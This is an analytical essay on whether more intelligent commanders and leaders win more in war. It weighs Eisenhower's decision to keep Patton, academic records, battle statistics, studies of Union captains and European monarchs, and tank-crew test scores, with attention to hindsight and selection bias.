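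This argument is a reconstruction, not one taken from a particular historian. The journalist Thomas Ricks comes close to part of it in a passage that Seliger quotes in *The Generals*, a review of Ricks's book of the same name. Ricks writes that Patton did things that would have gotten other officers fired, but that he kept his job because his superiors saw him, "accurately, as a man of unusual flaws and exceptional strengths". Ricks credits them with judging one man correctly. The argument also requires that this judgment took unusual intelligence, which Ricks doesn't claim.

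Eisenhower's letters support part of the argument, because they show that he weighed several things against each other. But the middle course he found, a private rebuke and an order to apologise, was fairly close to ignoring the offence.

### The two men's academic records

Neither man left a known score on a mental test, so the only independent measure of their intelligence is their marks at school. Both finished a little above the middle of their class at West Point. Eisenhower graduated in 1915, ranked 61st out of 164 according to the Eisenhower Foundation (2024), though the foundation's *West Point* page lists him as 64th academically and 125th in discipline. Patton finished 46th out of 103 in 1909, after five years at the academy.

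*Gen. George S. Patton, Jr. at West Point* (D'Este, 2006) lists Patton's final ranks by subject. He came 5th in drill regulations, 10th in practical military engineering, 16th in conduct and 80th in law. Of the two cadets, Patton had much the better conduct record, although he was the one who later needed disciplining. D'Este, his biographer, thinks Patton had dyslexia and would "undoubtedly" have graduated near the top without it. That could be true, but a biographer made this diagnosis long after Patton's death. If high marks count as evidence of intelligence and biographers can excuse low ones, marks can never be evidence that someone lacked intelligence.

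West Point marks also measured something fairly narrow, because teaching there relied heavily on rote memorisation. We Are The Mighty, a military news site, reports that this led Eisenhower to put his energy into football instead.

The marks were a poor guide to later careers too. James Patton (2015), in *The "Class the Stars Fell On" in the Great War*, counts 59 future generals among the 164 graduates of 1915. The top man in the class reached two stars, the man ranked 159th reached one, and Eisenhower and Bradley (44th) reached five. Berlin (1989), in *U.S. Army World War II Corps Commanders*, studied all 34 American officers who led a corps, a group of several divisions, in combat. Twenty-three had graduated from West Point, seven of them in the top third of their class and seven in the bottom third, which is about what random selection would have produced. One possible reason is that the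 best-ranked cadets often joined the engineers, whereas all 34 of Berlin's officers started in the infantry, cavalry or field artillery.

The Command and General Staff School at Fort Leavenworth, which trained mid-career officers to run divisions and corps, looks like a better measure. Its students solved tactical problems under pressure. Eisenhower came first out of 245 in 1926, according to the Eisenhower Presidential Library, and Berlin lists Patton as 25th out of 248 in an earlier class. But the scores were close. The Eisenhower Foundation's *The Watershed Years* says Eisenhower was 14th in October 1925 and that his study partner, Leonard Gerow, finished a fraction of a percentage point behind him. Berlin's table puts Gerow 11th. If both are right, a fraction of a percentage point separated the top eleven officers, and a couple of lucky answers could have reordered them.

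Eisenhower had also prepared unusually well, so his first place at Leavenworth reflected his schooling as well as his ability. He served in Panama from 1922 to 1924 under General Fox Conner, who had him read history, military science and philosophy and then helped him get into Leavenworth. Eisenhower called life with Conner "a sort of graduate school in military affairs".

A good Leavenworth result did not reliably predict good generalship either. Lloyd Fredendall finished 30th in a class of 151. In February 1943 he commanded the American corps at Kasserine Pass in Tunisia from a shelter he had ordered engineers to cut into the rock some 60 or 70 miles behind the front. The Germans beat his corps badly, and Eisenhower removed him. Oscar Griswold finished 189th out of 258 but became one of the Army's more successful corps commanders in the Pacific.

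Most of the corps commanders graduated in the upper half at Leavenworth, but the Army used the results to decide careers. Camacho (2009), in *The Leadership Development of Dwight D. Eisenhower and George S. Patton Jr*, explains that officers in the top quarter went onto the General Staff List and then to the Army War College. So high marks helped officers get senior commands whether or not those officers were better commanders. The records make it very unlikely that either Eisenhower or Patton was dull, but they can't show which was more intelligent, or that Eisenhower was more intelligent than the other officers who might have had his job.

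### Two men on the same side

The claim about war is that the more intelligent side has an advantage over its rivals, but the slapping affair shows only how Eisenhower managed Patton, a subordinate in his own army. For it to be evidence of an advantage over the Germans, we would need to know whether German commanders known to be less able than Eisenhower handled their own gifted troublemakers worse.

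The Calais deception is the only part of the story in which anyone tried to outwit an enemy, and it is weak evidence about intelligence. Marshall, not Eisenhower, thought of using Patton in it, and the Germans already expected a landing at Calais. A German analyst as clever as anyone in London could reasonably have drawn the wrong conclusion from the false reports of the Allies' double agents. The Allies' advantage would then have been better information rather than greater intelligence, and nobody has measured the intelligence of the analysts on either side.

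### Other explanations for keeping Patton

Eisenhower could have made the same decision for reasons that have little to do with general mental ability. Patton was an old friend. Eisenhower was also good at putting up with difficult people, partly by temperament and partly because he had months of practice as commander of an Anglo-American headquarters. He also had Marshall's support. Even a very intelligent theatre commander might have sacrificed Patton if he feared for his own job.

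When these officers wrote down what they valued in a general, they seldom listed intelligence. In 1942 Marshall named the vital qualifications as "leadership, force, and vigor". The Wilson Quarterly's *Failure to Lead*, a review of Ricks's book, gives a longer list of what Marshall looked for, including common sense, stamina, loyalty, optimism and the ability to work in a group. In 1909 Patton had written in the back of a textbook that a great general is aggressive, steady, energetic, healthy, strong in character and willing to accept responsibility. These officers may all have taken intelligence for granted in anyone they would consider. Camacho reports that Marshall once credited Eisenhower with a high degree of intelligence, but along with integrity, dignity, energy, organising genius and diplomatic ability. This is a patron's praise, and it doesn't show which of those qualities mattered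 in August 1943.

Eisenhower also depended on what other people told him. In *How Organizational Leaders Assess Subordinates*, Wagstaff (2017) uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, to work out when a superior can learn the truth about his officers from their colleagues, who may cover for them or try to get them fired. In Wagstaff's models and his cases from three wars, superiors judge subordinates better when the subordinates are generally of low quality and when they are easy to replace. Patton was hard to replace. Bradley and Lucas also kept quiet about the slaps, so an equally intelligent commander without the doctors' separate reporting channel might have heard about them first from a newspaper.

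### How often American generals lost their commands

The argument assumes that an ordinary superior would probably have dismissed Patton. How American superiors dealt with other generals provides a very rough check on this assumption.

Marshall removed about 600 officers before the United States entered the war. *General Failure* (2012), an article by Ricks for the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that during the war the Army removed for cause 16 of the 155 officers who commanded its divisions in combat, or about 10 percent. Berlin counts seven removals among the 34 corps commanders, or about 20 percent, including two purely for medical reasons. By contrast, Ricks found no evidence that the Army removed any general for ineffectiveness in combat in Iraq or Afghanistan.

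Patton, however, commanded an army, the level above a corps. *'The Marshall System' in World War II, Myth and Reality* (Carlson, 2020) studies six American commanders who, in Carlson's judgment, failed badly. Their superiors removed the two who commanded corps, and a third, Simon Buckner, died in action on Okinawa. The other three, Mark Clark, Courtney Hodges and Bradley, led armies or an army group and kept their commands. Carlson thinks personal connections strongly influenced the decisions to keep them. If superiors kept even army commanders who had failed in battle, keeping one who had just succeeded was normal.

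The comparison is imperfect because these generals had fought badly, while Patton had fought well but misbehaved. Eisenhower's explanation of another case suggests how he thought about the difference. In September 1943, a month after his letter to Patton, he told Marshall why Ernest Dawley had to lose his corps in Italy. He called Dawley "a splendid character" whose only fault was that he grew nervous and indecisive when the fighting was hard. "Battle leadership", he wrote, was the test for which the Army had trained its professional officers. That test justified removing Dawley but keeping Patton. Marshall and many other American generals applied much the same test, and an officer of ordinary intelligence could have applied it.

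### How much one decision can prove

Some invented numbers help here. Suppose that half of the commanders who might have held Eisenhower's post were highly intelligent and half were ordinary. Suppose also that 80 percent of the highly intelligent ones would have kept Patton, along with 60 percent of the ordinary ones. Out of 100 such commanders, 40 highly intelligent ones and 30 ordinary ones keep him. The chance that a commander who kept Patton is highly intelligent is then

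0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.57.

So learning that Eisenhower kept Patton should raise someone's confidence that Eisenhower was highly intelligent from 50 percent to only 57 percent. By Bayes' theorem, the size of that change depends on the ratio between the 80 and the 60. If most ordinary commanders would have done the same, the decision is weak evidence about the person who made it. Eleven independent decisions, each as informative as this one, would be needed to get from 50 percent to more than 95.

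A defender of the argument could say that 60 percent is much too high for ordinary commanders. If only 20 percent of them would have kept Patton, confidence rises to 80 percent. But the Army's treatment of its other army commanders suggests that 60 percent is too low. If 97 percent of highly intelligent superiors and 95 percent of ordinary ones would have kept him, confidence rises only to about 50.5 percent.

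Besides keeping Patton, Eisenhower chose the wording of the rebuke, demanded the apologies and limited how far Patton could be promoted. Ordinary commanders might have been less likely to do all of this than just to keep him, but there is no data on how many would have done the same.

Even a much larger rise in confidence would establish only that Eisenhower was intelligent, not that intelligence helps in war. It would be circular to infer his intelligence from the quality of the decision and then cite the decision as proof that intelligence produces good decisions.

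### Hindsight and the war without Patton

Keeping Patton looks wise because the Allies won and his army did well in France, but hindsight bias may affect that judgment. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told different groups different endings, and told some people no ending at all. People who had heard an ending tended to rate it as more likely, given the facts in the text, than people who had heard none. Asking people to ignore the outcome did not eliminate the bias.

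Eisenhower and Marshall also thought highly of Fredendall. Marshall had said of him that "you can see determination all over his face", and after Fredendall's troops captured Oran in Algeria in November 1942, Eisenhower wrote to Marshall, "I bless the day you urged Fredendall upon me." Three months later, Fredendall's troops were defeated at Kasserine. If Patton had failed in Normandy, historians would now quote Eisenhower's defence of him as an example of poor judgment, as they do these remarks.

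We can't know how much Eisenhower's decision to keep Patton helped, because we don't know how well a replacement would have done. Carlson praises several other American commanders, among them Lucian Truscott, J. Lawton Collins and William Simpson. Under one of them, the Third Army might have done nearly as well, or it might have crossed France more slowly, with many more deaths.

Removing a general could also work very well. The 90th Infantry Division did so badly in Normandy in June 1944 that Collins found none of its men fighting when he went to look. Its superiors removed two commanders in a couple of months, and the third turned it into what Bradley later called one of the most outstanding divisions in Europe. Ricks admits that some dismissals were mistakes, but he thinks the Army gained from the practice as a whole. He also points out that many of the dismissed men got a second chance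 in another job, and Patton could have had one too.

Carlson draws nearly the opposite lesson from Eisenhower's treatment of Patton. He thinks Eisenhower should have known better than to give an army to Hodges, who had not led a division or corps in battle, and was too concerned with sidelining Patton, a proven talent. He also blames Bradley for stopping Patton from closing the trap around the German forces near Falaise in August 1944, which he thinks may have prolonged the war into 1945. Hindsight may bias Carlson as much as it biases Eisenhower's admirers. But if Carlson is right, Eisenhower's careful middle course showed poor judgment because it put cautious men above a better general.

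### Choosing cases by how they turned out

People remember the Patton affair because Patton became famous and his side won. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) explains the problem with choosing cases this way. Researchers who study only cases with the outcome they want to explain can find what those cases share, but they can't tell whether cases without the outcome share it too. Geddes retested the arguments of three highly regarded studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and the conclusions of all three changed.

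The Patton argument also looks weaker once we include Eisenhower's worse decisions. His patience with a valued subordinate preceded both the Third Army's advance across France and the fighting in the Hürtgen Forest in the autumn of 1944, where, by Carlson's account, Hodges kept sending divisions into a deathtrap he could have bypassed. Eisenhower afterwards praised Hodges for an "unbroken record of tactical accomplishment". Someone who looks only at Patton will conclude that Eisenhower knew which generals to be patient with, but the two cases together may show that he was patient with nearly all his army commanders, including Patton.

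Carlson's study has the same weakness in reverse, because he chose six generals who failed. He shows that patronage from Marshall and Eisenhower helped them to rise, but patronage can't explain why they failed, because it helped successful generals too. Berlin found personal connections to Marshall, Eisenhower or Lesley McNair, who ran the Army's training, for 21 of the 34 corps commanders.

Selection bias is a problem even for a historian who cares only about Patton and not about generals as a whole. *Insights and Pitfalls* (Collier and Mahoney, 1996) argues that qualitative researchers have reason to worry about it even when they don't want to generalise. The statement that Eisenhower's intelligence caused the good result includes a claim about what a less intelligent man would have done, and only other cases can support that claim.

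Studying individual leaders can still be useful. Byman and Pollack (2001), in *Let Us Now Praise Great Men*, defend the practice against political scientists who prefer to explain wars by the balance of power or by institutions. One of those scholars, Kenneth Waltz, had argued that human nature can't explain why wars break out at some times and not others, because it is constant. Byman and Pollack reply that people differ, so differences between leaders could explain differences in what states do. Parasiliti (2001), in *The First Image Revisited*, disputed their call for more attention to leaders' personalities. Byman and Pollack expect individuals to matter most when power is concentrated in one person's hands, when institutions conflict, and in times of great change. The decision about Patton fits the first condition well, since both Marshall and the Secretary of War left it to Eisenhower.

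But a leader can matter enormously for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Byman and Pollack open with Frederick the Great of Prussia. He was a masterful general by their account, yet in January 1762 he was close to defeat by Austria, France and Russia. Prussia survived because the Russian empress Elizabeth died and her successor Peter, who idolised Frederick, made peace and took the Russian armies home.

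They also acknowledge a selection problem. They list aggressive or vain rulers who started great wars, such as Napoleon and Hitler, but concede in a footnote that other rulers may have had the same traits, stayed at peace, and so never become known for them. Their main evidence is five historical cases in which they argue that individuals were crucial. Those cases can show that leaders sometimes matter, but not how often they do.

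### Truman and MacArthur

President Harry Truman made the opposite decision about General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces in Korea in the spring of 1951 and wanted to widen the war against China. MacArthur publicly undercut Truman's plan to seek a ceasefire, and he criticised the administration's policy in a letter to the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, who read it out there. Truman dismissed him on 11 April, with the support of Marshall, who was by then Secretary of Defense. The dismissal was very unpopular with the public, but many historians have since approved of it because it upheld civilian control of the military.

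Truman gets credit for good judgment because he dismissed a celebrated general, and Eisenhower gets credit because he kept one. If either choice can count as a sign of intelligence, the choice alone is not evidence of it. Admirers of both men could fairly answer that the skill lay in seeing how the situations differed. MacArthur was challenging the president's policy, which Patton had not done in 1943, and Truman already had an excellent replacement in Korea, Matthew Ridgway. But then they need a standard for the right decision that they could have stated before the results were known.

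The case also complicates the use of academic records as a measure of intelligence, since MacArthur had graduated first in his class at West Point and Truman had no college degree.

### What a better test would need

To test the idea properly, a historian would need a list of cases chosen without regard to who won, such as every serious complaint of misconduct against a general in several armies, including those that lost. The historian would also need a measure of each superior's intelligence from before the war and a record of what happened to the accused generals' commands, good or bad.

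The historian would struggle to find enough cases. If the true figures were the invented 80 and 60 percent, the historian would need roughly 80 superiors of each kind, or 160 in all, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent threshold. Each superior would also need a different subordinate like Patton. Only 155 officers commanded American Army divisions in combat in the entire war.

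With so few cases, a close reading of each becomes more valuable. Political scientists call one such method process tracing, which follows a decision through its documents to see which explanation fits the sequence. Some evidence must be present for an explanation to remain plausible. If Eisenhower weighed several considerations together, his letters should mention them, and they do. This is consistent with the explanation from intelligence but does little to support it, since an experienced officer of ordinary ability could have written the same letters. Stronger evidence would be something that hardly anyone but a very intelligent commander would have written, such as a correct prediction, with reasons, that his colleagues had missed. To limit hindsight, the historian could ask readers who did not know the names or the results to grade the reasoning in the letters.

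The surviving letters contain little of that stronger kind of evidence. Eisenhower's reasons for keeping Patton in 1943 were sensible but not subtle, and in 1944 Marshall framed the choice for him. At least two men deliberated, so even a historian who could measure Eisenhower's intelligence perfectly would have to work out how much of the decision to credit to Marshall's.

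## Whether better commanders win more battles and wars

A historian can learn little about intelligence from one decision by one general, but records survive of hundreds of generals and thousands of officers. These records first help test premise 1, that decisions shape the outcomes of wars, as well as resources and chance. If the premise is true, some commanders should win more often than luck and the size of their forces would predict. Such a pattern would show that command ability matters, meaning whatever makes a person good at leading forces in war. It would not yet show that intelligence matters, because command ability also includes courage, experience and the trust of subordinates.

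### Luck in a general's record

In a well-known story from the Second World War, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, how many generals were great. Groves said about 3 in 100. Fermi asked what made a general great, and Groves said winning five major battles in a row. Fermi replied that a general with an even chance in each battle has a 1 in 32 chance of winning five in a row, which is also about 3 in 100. The conversation may never have happened. In *Is the Result Due to Mathematical Probability or Individual Merit?*, Hunter traces the story through the statistician W. Edwards Deming to the military historian John Keegan, who wrote only that "there is a story".

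The arithmetic is right either way, but the match between the two figures is not evidence that all generals are equally good, because Groves was guessing and nobody had counted.

A short winning streak may not show that a general is skilled. Suppose one general in ten is skilled and wins 70 percent of evenly matched battles, while the others win half. By Bayes' theorem, four straight wins then raise the probability that a general is skilled from 10 percent to only 30 percent. Groves's five wins raise it to 37 percent. Ten straight wins would raise it to 76 percent, but few generals command in ten major battles.

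A real general's skill is harder to judge from his record. Armies are seldom evenly matched, and winning five battles with twice the enemy's men is very little evidence of skill. Governments also give winners more battles and dismiss losers, so the length of a general's record depends partly on luck in his early battles.

Fighter pilots make a cleaner test because so many of them fought so often. Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Theory of aces* uses the records of 2,894 German fighter pilots of the First World War. The German air service credited these pilots with 6,759 victories, and the enemy killed or captured 810 of them. They were therefore defeated in 10.7 percent of fights with a recorded result. Manfred von Richthofen, the "Red Baron", had 80 victories before his death. If every pilot had faced the same 10.7 percent risk in each fight, the chance that at least one of them would score 80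 or more would still have been 29 percent.

Pure luck doesn't fit the rest of the data, though. About 25 percent of pilots lost their first recorded fight. Of those who reached a fifth, 7 percent lost it, and after about ten fights the rate levelled off near 3 percent. Either the weaker pilots died early or the survivors learned, and the records don't show which. Simkin and Roychowdhury assumed that nobody learned, which makes the differences in inborn skill look as large as possible. Even so, they put Richthofen's risk of defeat at 2.5 percent per fight and estimated that 27 percent of the pilots were at least as good.

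They conclude that the top aces owed their scores mostly to luck. Luck may explain most of the gap between Richthofen and other good pilots, but not the gap between him and average ones. A pilot with a 2.5 percent risk of losing each fight has a 13 percent chance of winning 80 in a row. At the average risk of 10.7 percent, the chance is about 1 in 8,500. Several hundred pilots were skilled enough to have a realistic chance at a score like Richthofen's, and he reached it rather than one of the others because he was luckier.

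Nobody has data this good on generals, who fight a handful of battles each, with different odds and a different army every time. The pilot data is useful for thinking about luck but not about intelligence, because shooting down aircraft takes eyesight, reflexes and nerve.

### Statistics on battles

Since most generals fight few battles, researchers can pool the battles of many generals and test whether the better-led side tends to win after accounting for numbers. Rotte and Schmidt (2002) did this in *On the Production of Victory* for battles fought between 1600 and 1973, treating troops, leadership, morale and surprise as among the inputs that produce victory. They found that superior numbers remained crucial throughout the period despite changes in weapons, and that leadership, morale and surprise also remained important. They were explaining tactical success, so their findings support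 premise 1 at most for battles, not for wars.

In *Finding the Important Factors in Battle Outcomes*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Yigit (2000) analysed a US Army data set of 660 battles from 1600 to 1982. The data set has more than 140 entries for each battle, including one for the leaders' command capability. Yigit sorted 552 of the battles into 17 campaigns and found that the attacker's chance of winning rose with the ratio of attackers to defenders, though smaller forces often won.

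The thesis contains no evidence that better generals caused those upsets. Its findings concern force ratios, casualties and how widely armies spread their troops, not the effect of leadership. Terrain, weather, morale, surprise and luck can all help a smaller force win.

The most serious problem with this kind of data is that historians who rate the generalship in a battle already know who won, and hindsight can raise the winner's rating. They can count the soldiers on each side without this bias. The effect could be large. Suppose leadership made no difference to who won, but historians called the winner the better general in 30 percent of battles just because he had won, and picked the better general at random in the rest. The "better-led" side would then have won 65 percent of the time, and a statistician would report a strong effect of leadership that did not exist. Ratings of morale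 have the same weakness. Ratings of surprise probably have less of it, because there is often independent evidence of what the defenders expected.

A partial remedy is to describe commanders using biographical facts instead of ratings of their battles. The result of a later battle cannot change an officer's schooling or prewar service, although it can change a biographer's opinion of him. *Allegiance, Ability, and Achievement in the American Civil War* (Arnold, Chatagnier and Hollibaugh 2020) combines data on more than 250 battles with biographical information on hundreds of commanders. It finds that more competent commanders significantly improved the Union's results, while Confederate success was associated with commanders' loyalty instead.

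If competence is mainly a matter of intelligence, the difference between the two sides is puzzling, because intelligence should have helped both. Confederate commanders may have differed less from one another in competence, so competence could explain less of the difference in their results. Loyal officers may also have held on longer in a war that was going badly. The Union result is hard to interpret too, because armies don't assign generals at random. If the Union gave its most competent generals the best-supplied armies, some of the success credited to their skill came from better supplies.

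Kılıç (2024), in *Assessing the Role of Military Leaders' Attributes in Military Effectiveness*, collected data on the careers of about 900 Ottoman commanders, including their academic performance, which is closer to a measure of intelligence. The Ottomans lost the First Balkan War of 1912–13 badly, but in 1915 and early 1916 they held off the Allied landings at Gallipoli. Between the two, the war minister, Enver Pasha, purged the officer corps. Kılıç argues that the new commanders were more competent and that this helped the Ottomans win at Gallipoli.

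That may be right, but a German mission was also reforming the army in those years, and at Gallipoli the Ottomans had the advantage of high ground above the beaches. The statistical part of the thesis doesn't resolve this, because it explains officers' promotions rather than their victories. Promotion is a doubtful measure of performance, since superiors decide on it knowing how the war went and may reward connections.

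Statistical rankings of individual generals have even more problems. Ethan Arsht's ranking puts Napoleon first and makes Robert E. Lee look like a failure. We Are The Mighty notes that generals such as Patton score low partly because they commanded in relatively few battles, and that the ranking doesn't measure overall strategy. A general who fought for twenty years has more chances to win battles than an equally good one who fought for two. Battle results also can't separate a general's skill from the quality of his army, and Napoleon had one of the best armies in Europe.

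### Captains in the Union Army

Economists can estimate a leader's contribution without relying on anyone's opinion of the leader. They judge teachers, for example, by how much more their pupils learn than similar pupils elsewhere. Ferrara, Dippel and Heblich (2025), in *Frontline Leadership*, applied this method to Union Army captains in the American Civil War.

A captain led a company of about 100 men. He had little power to make them stay, because nearly all were volunteers and the army rarely punished deserters severely. About 220,000 of its 2.2 million soldiers deserted, and it executed 147 of them. Ferrara and colleagues therefore judged a captain by how well he kept his men from leaving. For 8,537 companies, they worked out from state records how many men deserted in each week of the war. They then set aside every week with any fighting and fitted an equation that, in simplified form,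 is

desertions = captain + colonel + make-up of the company + calendar week + chance.

A company's make-up includes its size and how many of its men came from the same county or country as each other or the captain. A captain's score is his term in the equation. He scores well if fewer of his men left than one would expect from a similar company in the same week under the same colonel.

The captains' scores were tested on the 19 largest land battles of the war, which had not been used to calculate them. On the day of a battle and the two days after it, desertions rose by 4.3 percent in companies whose captains scored below the median and by 2.5 percent in companies whose captains scored above it. This test avoids the circularity of most praise of past generals, because the captains were scored on quiet weeks in camp rather than on the battles used to measure the outcome.

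A captain's score had no relation to his predecessor's or to how many men had deserted under that predecessor, which suggests that good captains did not earn their scores simply by inheriting steady companies. Ferrara and colleagues also studied companies whose captain died in battle. When the replacement was better by one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average captain and one in the top sixth, desertions on the day of the next major battle fell by about 7 percent. That estimate excludes companies whose new captain was worse than the old one.

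Fewer desertions do not always mean more victories. In an appendix's comparison of 119 battles, the Union was more likely to win when a larger share of its captains came from the top 5 percent. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with a chance of victory about 10 percentage points higher. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the estimate is imprecise and, after an adjustment for the large number of control variables, the equation predicts the winner no better than the Union's average rate of victory does.

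The good captains seem to have shared courage more than cleverness. The economists used 125 digitised battle maps to check whether some captains kept their men together by keeping them out of danger. Regiments with better captains stood no farther from the enemy than others. About 7 percent more of their men died in battle for each standard deviation in captain quality, and these regiments were also more likely to lose a captain. The economists think the better captains led by example.

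Ferrara and colleagues found 10,742 of the captains in the 1860 census, and the captains' scores had no clear relation to their age, wealth, literacy, occupation or experience as managers. (The paper's conclusion describes effective leaders as "older", but its own comparison found no effect of age.) Captains did improve on the job, mostly in the first few months, but the gain over an average period of command was only about 4 percent of a standard deviation. The army did not promote good captains more often than bad ones.

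Intelligence may still have made a difference to captains, since nobody gave them mental tests, and literacy and a well-paid job are very rough signs of intelligence. Their later careers are slightly more informative. Captains who scored one standard deviation higher in the war had occupations that paid about 7 percent more in 1870, but the good captains had not held better-paid occupations than the others in 1860. General mental ability should have helped them both before and after the war, so the scores probably measure something else, such as a talent for managing people that the war revealed or developed.

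The study also found that the identity of a company's captain explained more of the variation in desertion than the identity of its colonel or any of the generals above him. Van Dam (2026), in the *Washington Post* column *Frontline leaders are disappearing. The Civil War shows why that's a problem*, reports that a captain had more than three times as much influence on desertion as any general. Van Dam infers that good captains under unremarkable generals would make a far better army than "crummy captains" under a brilliant general.

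That goes much too far. Soldiers saw their captain every day and might never speak to a general, so captains should affect desertion more than any other outcome. A general can lose a battle by marching to the wrong place without a single man deserting. Dippel and Ferrara (2023) acknowledge in *What makes Effective Leaders?*, an earlier version of the study, that the captains' scores do not cover strategic or military thinking. So the study is good evidence that individual leaders affect how soldiers behave in war, which is part of premise 1, but almost no evidence about planning, where one would expect intelligence to help most.

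### Winning battles and losing wars

Premise 1 is about wars, and a side can win most of the battles and still lose the war. Cathal Nolan, a military historian at Boston University, thinks this is what usually happens to brilliant commanders. In *Do Generals Matter?* (2019), he accepts that a superior general may win a battle or even a campaign. But in a major war between modern powers, the loser of the first campaign usually has territory to retreat into, men and factories it has not yet used, and other countries with reason to join it. If it keeps fighting, the war turns into attrition, in which each side slowly wears down the other's men and equipment. The side that can endure longer wins, regardless of which side has the better generals.

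Germany in the Second World War is the clearest example of a side that won major battles but lost the war. Between 1939 and 1941 its army defeated Poland and France and captured several hundred thousand Soviet soldiers around Kiev. Yet the Soviet Union did not collapse, and by the end of 1941 Germany was at war with it, the British Empire and the United States. Nolan writes that two years of triumph "only delayed the foreseeable catastrophe of 1945". He sees the same pattern in Hannibal, who won at Cannae, and in Napoleon, who crushed the Austrians and Russians at Austerlitz in 1805 but had lost everything ten years later. He suspects that people overrate such commanders because battles are more exciting to read about than attrition.

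Nolan's examples also have a selection problem. Brilliant armies that lost are easy to find, but others won quickly, as Prussia did when it defeated Austria in seven weeks in 1866. Patient defenders also sometimes lose. France spent the winter of 1939 waiting behind its fortifications with Britain as its ally, and Germany defeated it in six weeks the following year. Nolan allows for exceptions and says that patient defenders have won "far more often" than aggressors who relied on quick victories. His article does not count the cases, and the result of a count would depend heavily on which wars he included.

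The best reply to Nolan draws on his own examples. He praises "wiser leaders" who told their armies to avoid decisive battles, let the aggressor waste his strength against prepared defences, and used the time to gather allies and mobilise their countries. If such leaders win more often, then their decisions do shape the outcomes of wars, but the decisions that matter most are about strategy and politics, not about how to win a battle. The losers' worst mistakes were also strategic and political. Battlefield skill could not make up for Hitler's decisions to invade the Soviet Union while still at war with Britain and, in December 1941, to declare war on the United States, which no treaty obliged him to do.

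Nolan could answer that endurance is mostly not a choice. Russia could retreat for hundreds of miles in 1812 because it had hundreds of miles to spare, and no Belgian leader, however wise, could have done the same. He writes that war is "too complex even for a genius to control". This is a fair point, and it limits how much the reply proves. The patient winners he describes generally had more resources than the aggressor, or found allies who did, so their success supports the claim that good decisions matter in war but not the claim that they can substitute for half an army.

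A second reply is that a general can give his side an advantage and still lose the war. His results should be compared with how the same side would have done under someone else. Robert E. Lee's career comes unusually close to allowing that comparison. In 1862 a Union army was approaching Richmond, the Confederate capital, when the Confederate commander there, Joseph Johnston, was wounded and Lee replaced him. Within weeks Lee had driven the Union army back in the Seven Days Battles. OUPblog argues that this and his later victories against great odds took the Confederacy "to the brink of independence", although it lost the war. Similarly, Frederick the Great needed the Russian empress to die when she did, but a worse general might have lost Prussia before then.

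Historians can't know how Johnston would have done. If the Confederacy was going to lose anyway, Lee's victories hurt it by making the war longer and bloodier. Whether Lee gave his side a strategic advantage therefore depends on how close it came to winning.

### Kings and their wars

If the important decisions are strategic and political, it makes sense to look at the people who decided whether to fight at all. *History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) studies 339 European monarchs from 13 states between about 1000 and 1800. It addresses intelligence more directly than any of the work on commanders because it uses ratings of each ruler's mental ability, which the American historian Frederick Adams Woods made in the early twentieth century from reference works and national histories.

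Woods tried to judge the rulers separately from how their countries had fared, but he knew how the reigns had turned out. The two economists therefore needed a cause of differences in ability that did not depend on his opinions, and they used inbreeding. Ruling families married their relatives for centuries without knowing that this could harm their children's minds, and the throne passed to the next heir by birth, regardless of ability. Charles II of Spain was as inbred as the child of a brother and sister. About half of this came from his parents being uncle and niece, and the rest came from earlier marriages between relatives.

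More inbred monarchs had lower ability ratings, and their states did worse. Ottinger and Voigtländer use only the differences in ability that inbreeding predicts, and estimate that a ruler one standard deviation abler expanded the state's territory by about 16 percent. Less inbred, abler rulers also fought fewer wars with other states but won a larger share of their battles. Part of their success seems to have come from choosing their wars carefully, which fits the reply to Nolan well.

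The method works only if inbreeding affected states mainly through the ruler's mind. In an exploratory analysis, about three quarters of the effect ran through mental ability and much less through temperament, while physical traits such as height and lifespan did not seem to matter. But the ratings of ability and temperament come from people reading old biographies, and a biographer may describe an unlucky king as a stupid one. Woods's prejudices probably did not create the result, because he believed that marriages within successful dynasties would produce better rulers, and the data show the opposite. Border changes are also much harder to bias than opinions, although kings gained land through marriage and treaties as well as war.

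The effect of a ruler's ability nearly vanished where parliaments or other institutions seriously limited what the monarch could do.

This study is the strongest evidence so far that a leader's mental ability can change what a state gets from its wars. But it mostly concerns the lower end of the range of ability, because inbreeding can make a king much duller, while avoiding it does not make him brilliant. The study can therefore show how much a state lost by having a dull king more reliably than how much it would have gained from a brilliant one.

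## What tests of mental ability show about soldiers, officers and leaders

Ottinger and Voigtländer had to rely on a historian's opinion of how clever each king was. Modern soldiers have taken written tests, often years before anyone measured how well they fought, so the outcome of a fight can't have influenced their scores. Researchers can therefore use these scores to test premise 2, that more intelligent actors make better decisions in war.

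The US Army began testing recruits in 1917, but not everyone in the Army thought the scores mattered. In a 1986 study of Army recruiting, the Congressional Budget Office quotes an officer who described a draftee with a very low score as "a model of loyalty, reliability, cheerfulness" and asked why anyone should care about the man's intelligence.

The Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT) is a score the American military calculates from parts of the written aptitude test that every recruit takes. The score is a percentile rank relative to all young Americans. The military uses it to sort recruits into Category I (93rd percentile and above), II (65th to 92nd), IIIA (50th to 64th), IIIB (31st to 49th), IV (10th to 30th) and V (below the 10th), and it may not enlist anyone in Category V.

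### Tank crews

In 1984 Barry Scribner and three colleagues at West Point compared AFQT scores with the live gunnery results of 1,131 tank crews at Grafenwöhr, a training ground in West Germany. They used regression to separate the effect of the commander's and gunner's scores from that of their education and experience. According to CBO, their equation for the older M60 tank predicted 10.2 "tank-equivalent kills" if the commander and gunner were both in Category I and 5.8 if both were in Category IV, a difference of about 75 percent. For the newer M1 tank, the figures were 12.8 and 10.7, a difference of 20 percent.

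Two Category IV men in an M1 could expect to do slightly better than two Category I men in an M60. The newer tank made up for the widest gap in test scores that the Army would normally see.

The gunner's score also mattered more than the commander's. A review by the research organisation RAND gives figures from the version that Scribner and colleagues published in 1986. Replacing a Category IV man with a Category IIIA man improved performance by 34 percentage points if he was the gunner and by 20.3 if he was the commander. On the M1, the commander's score made hardly any difference. This is evidence against premise 2, because the commander makes most of the decisions in a tank and the gunner mostly aims.

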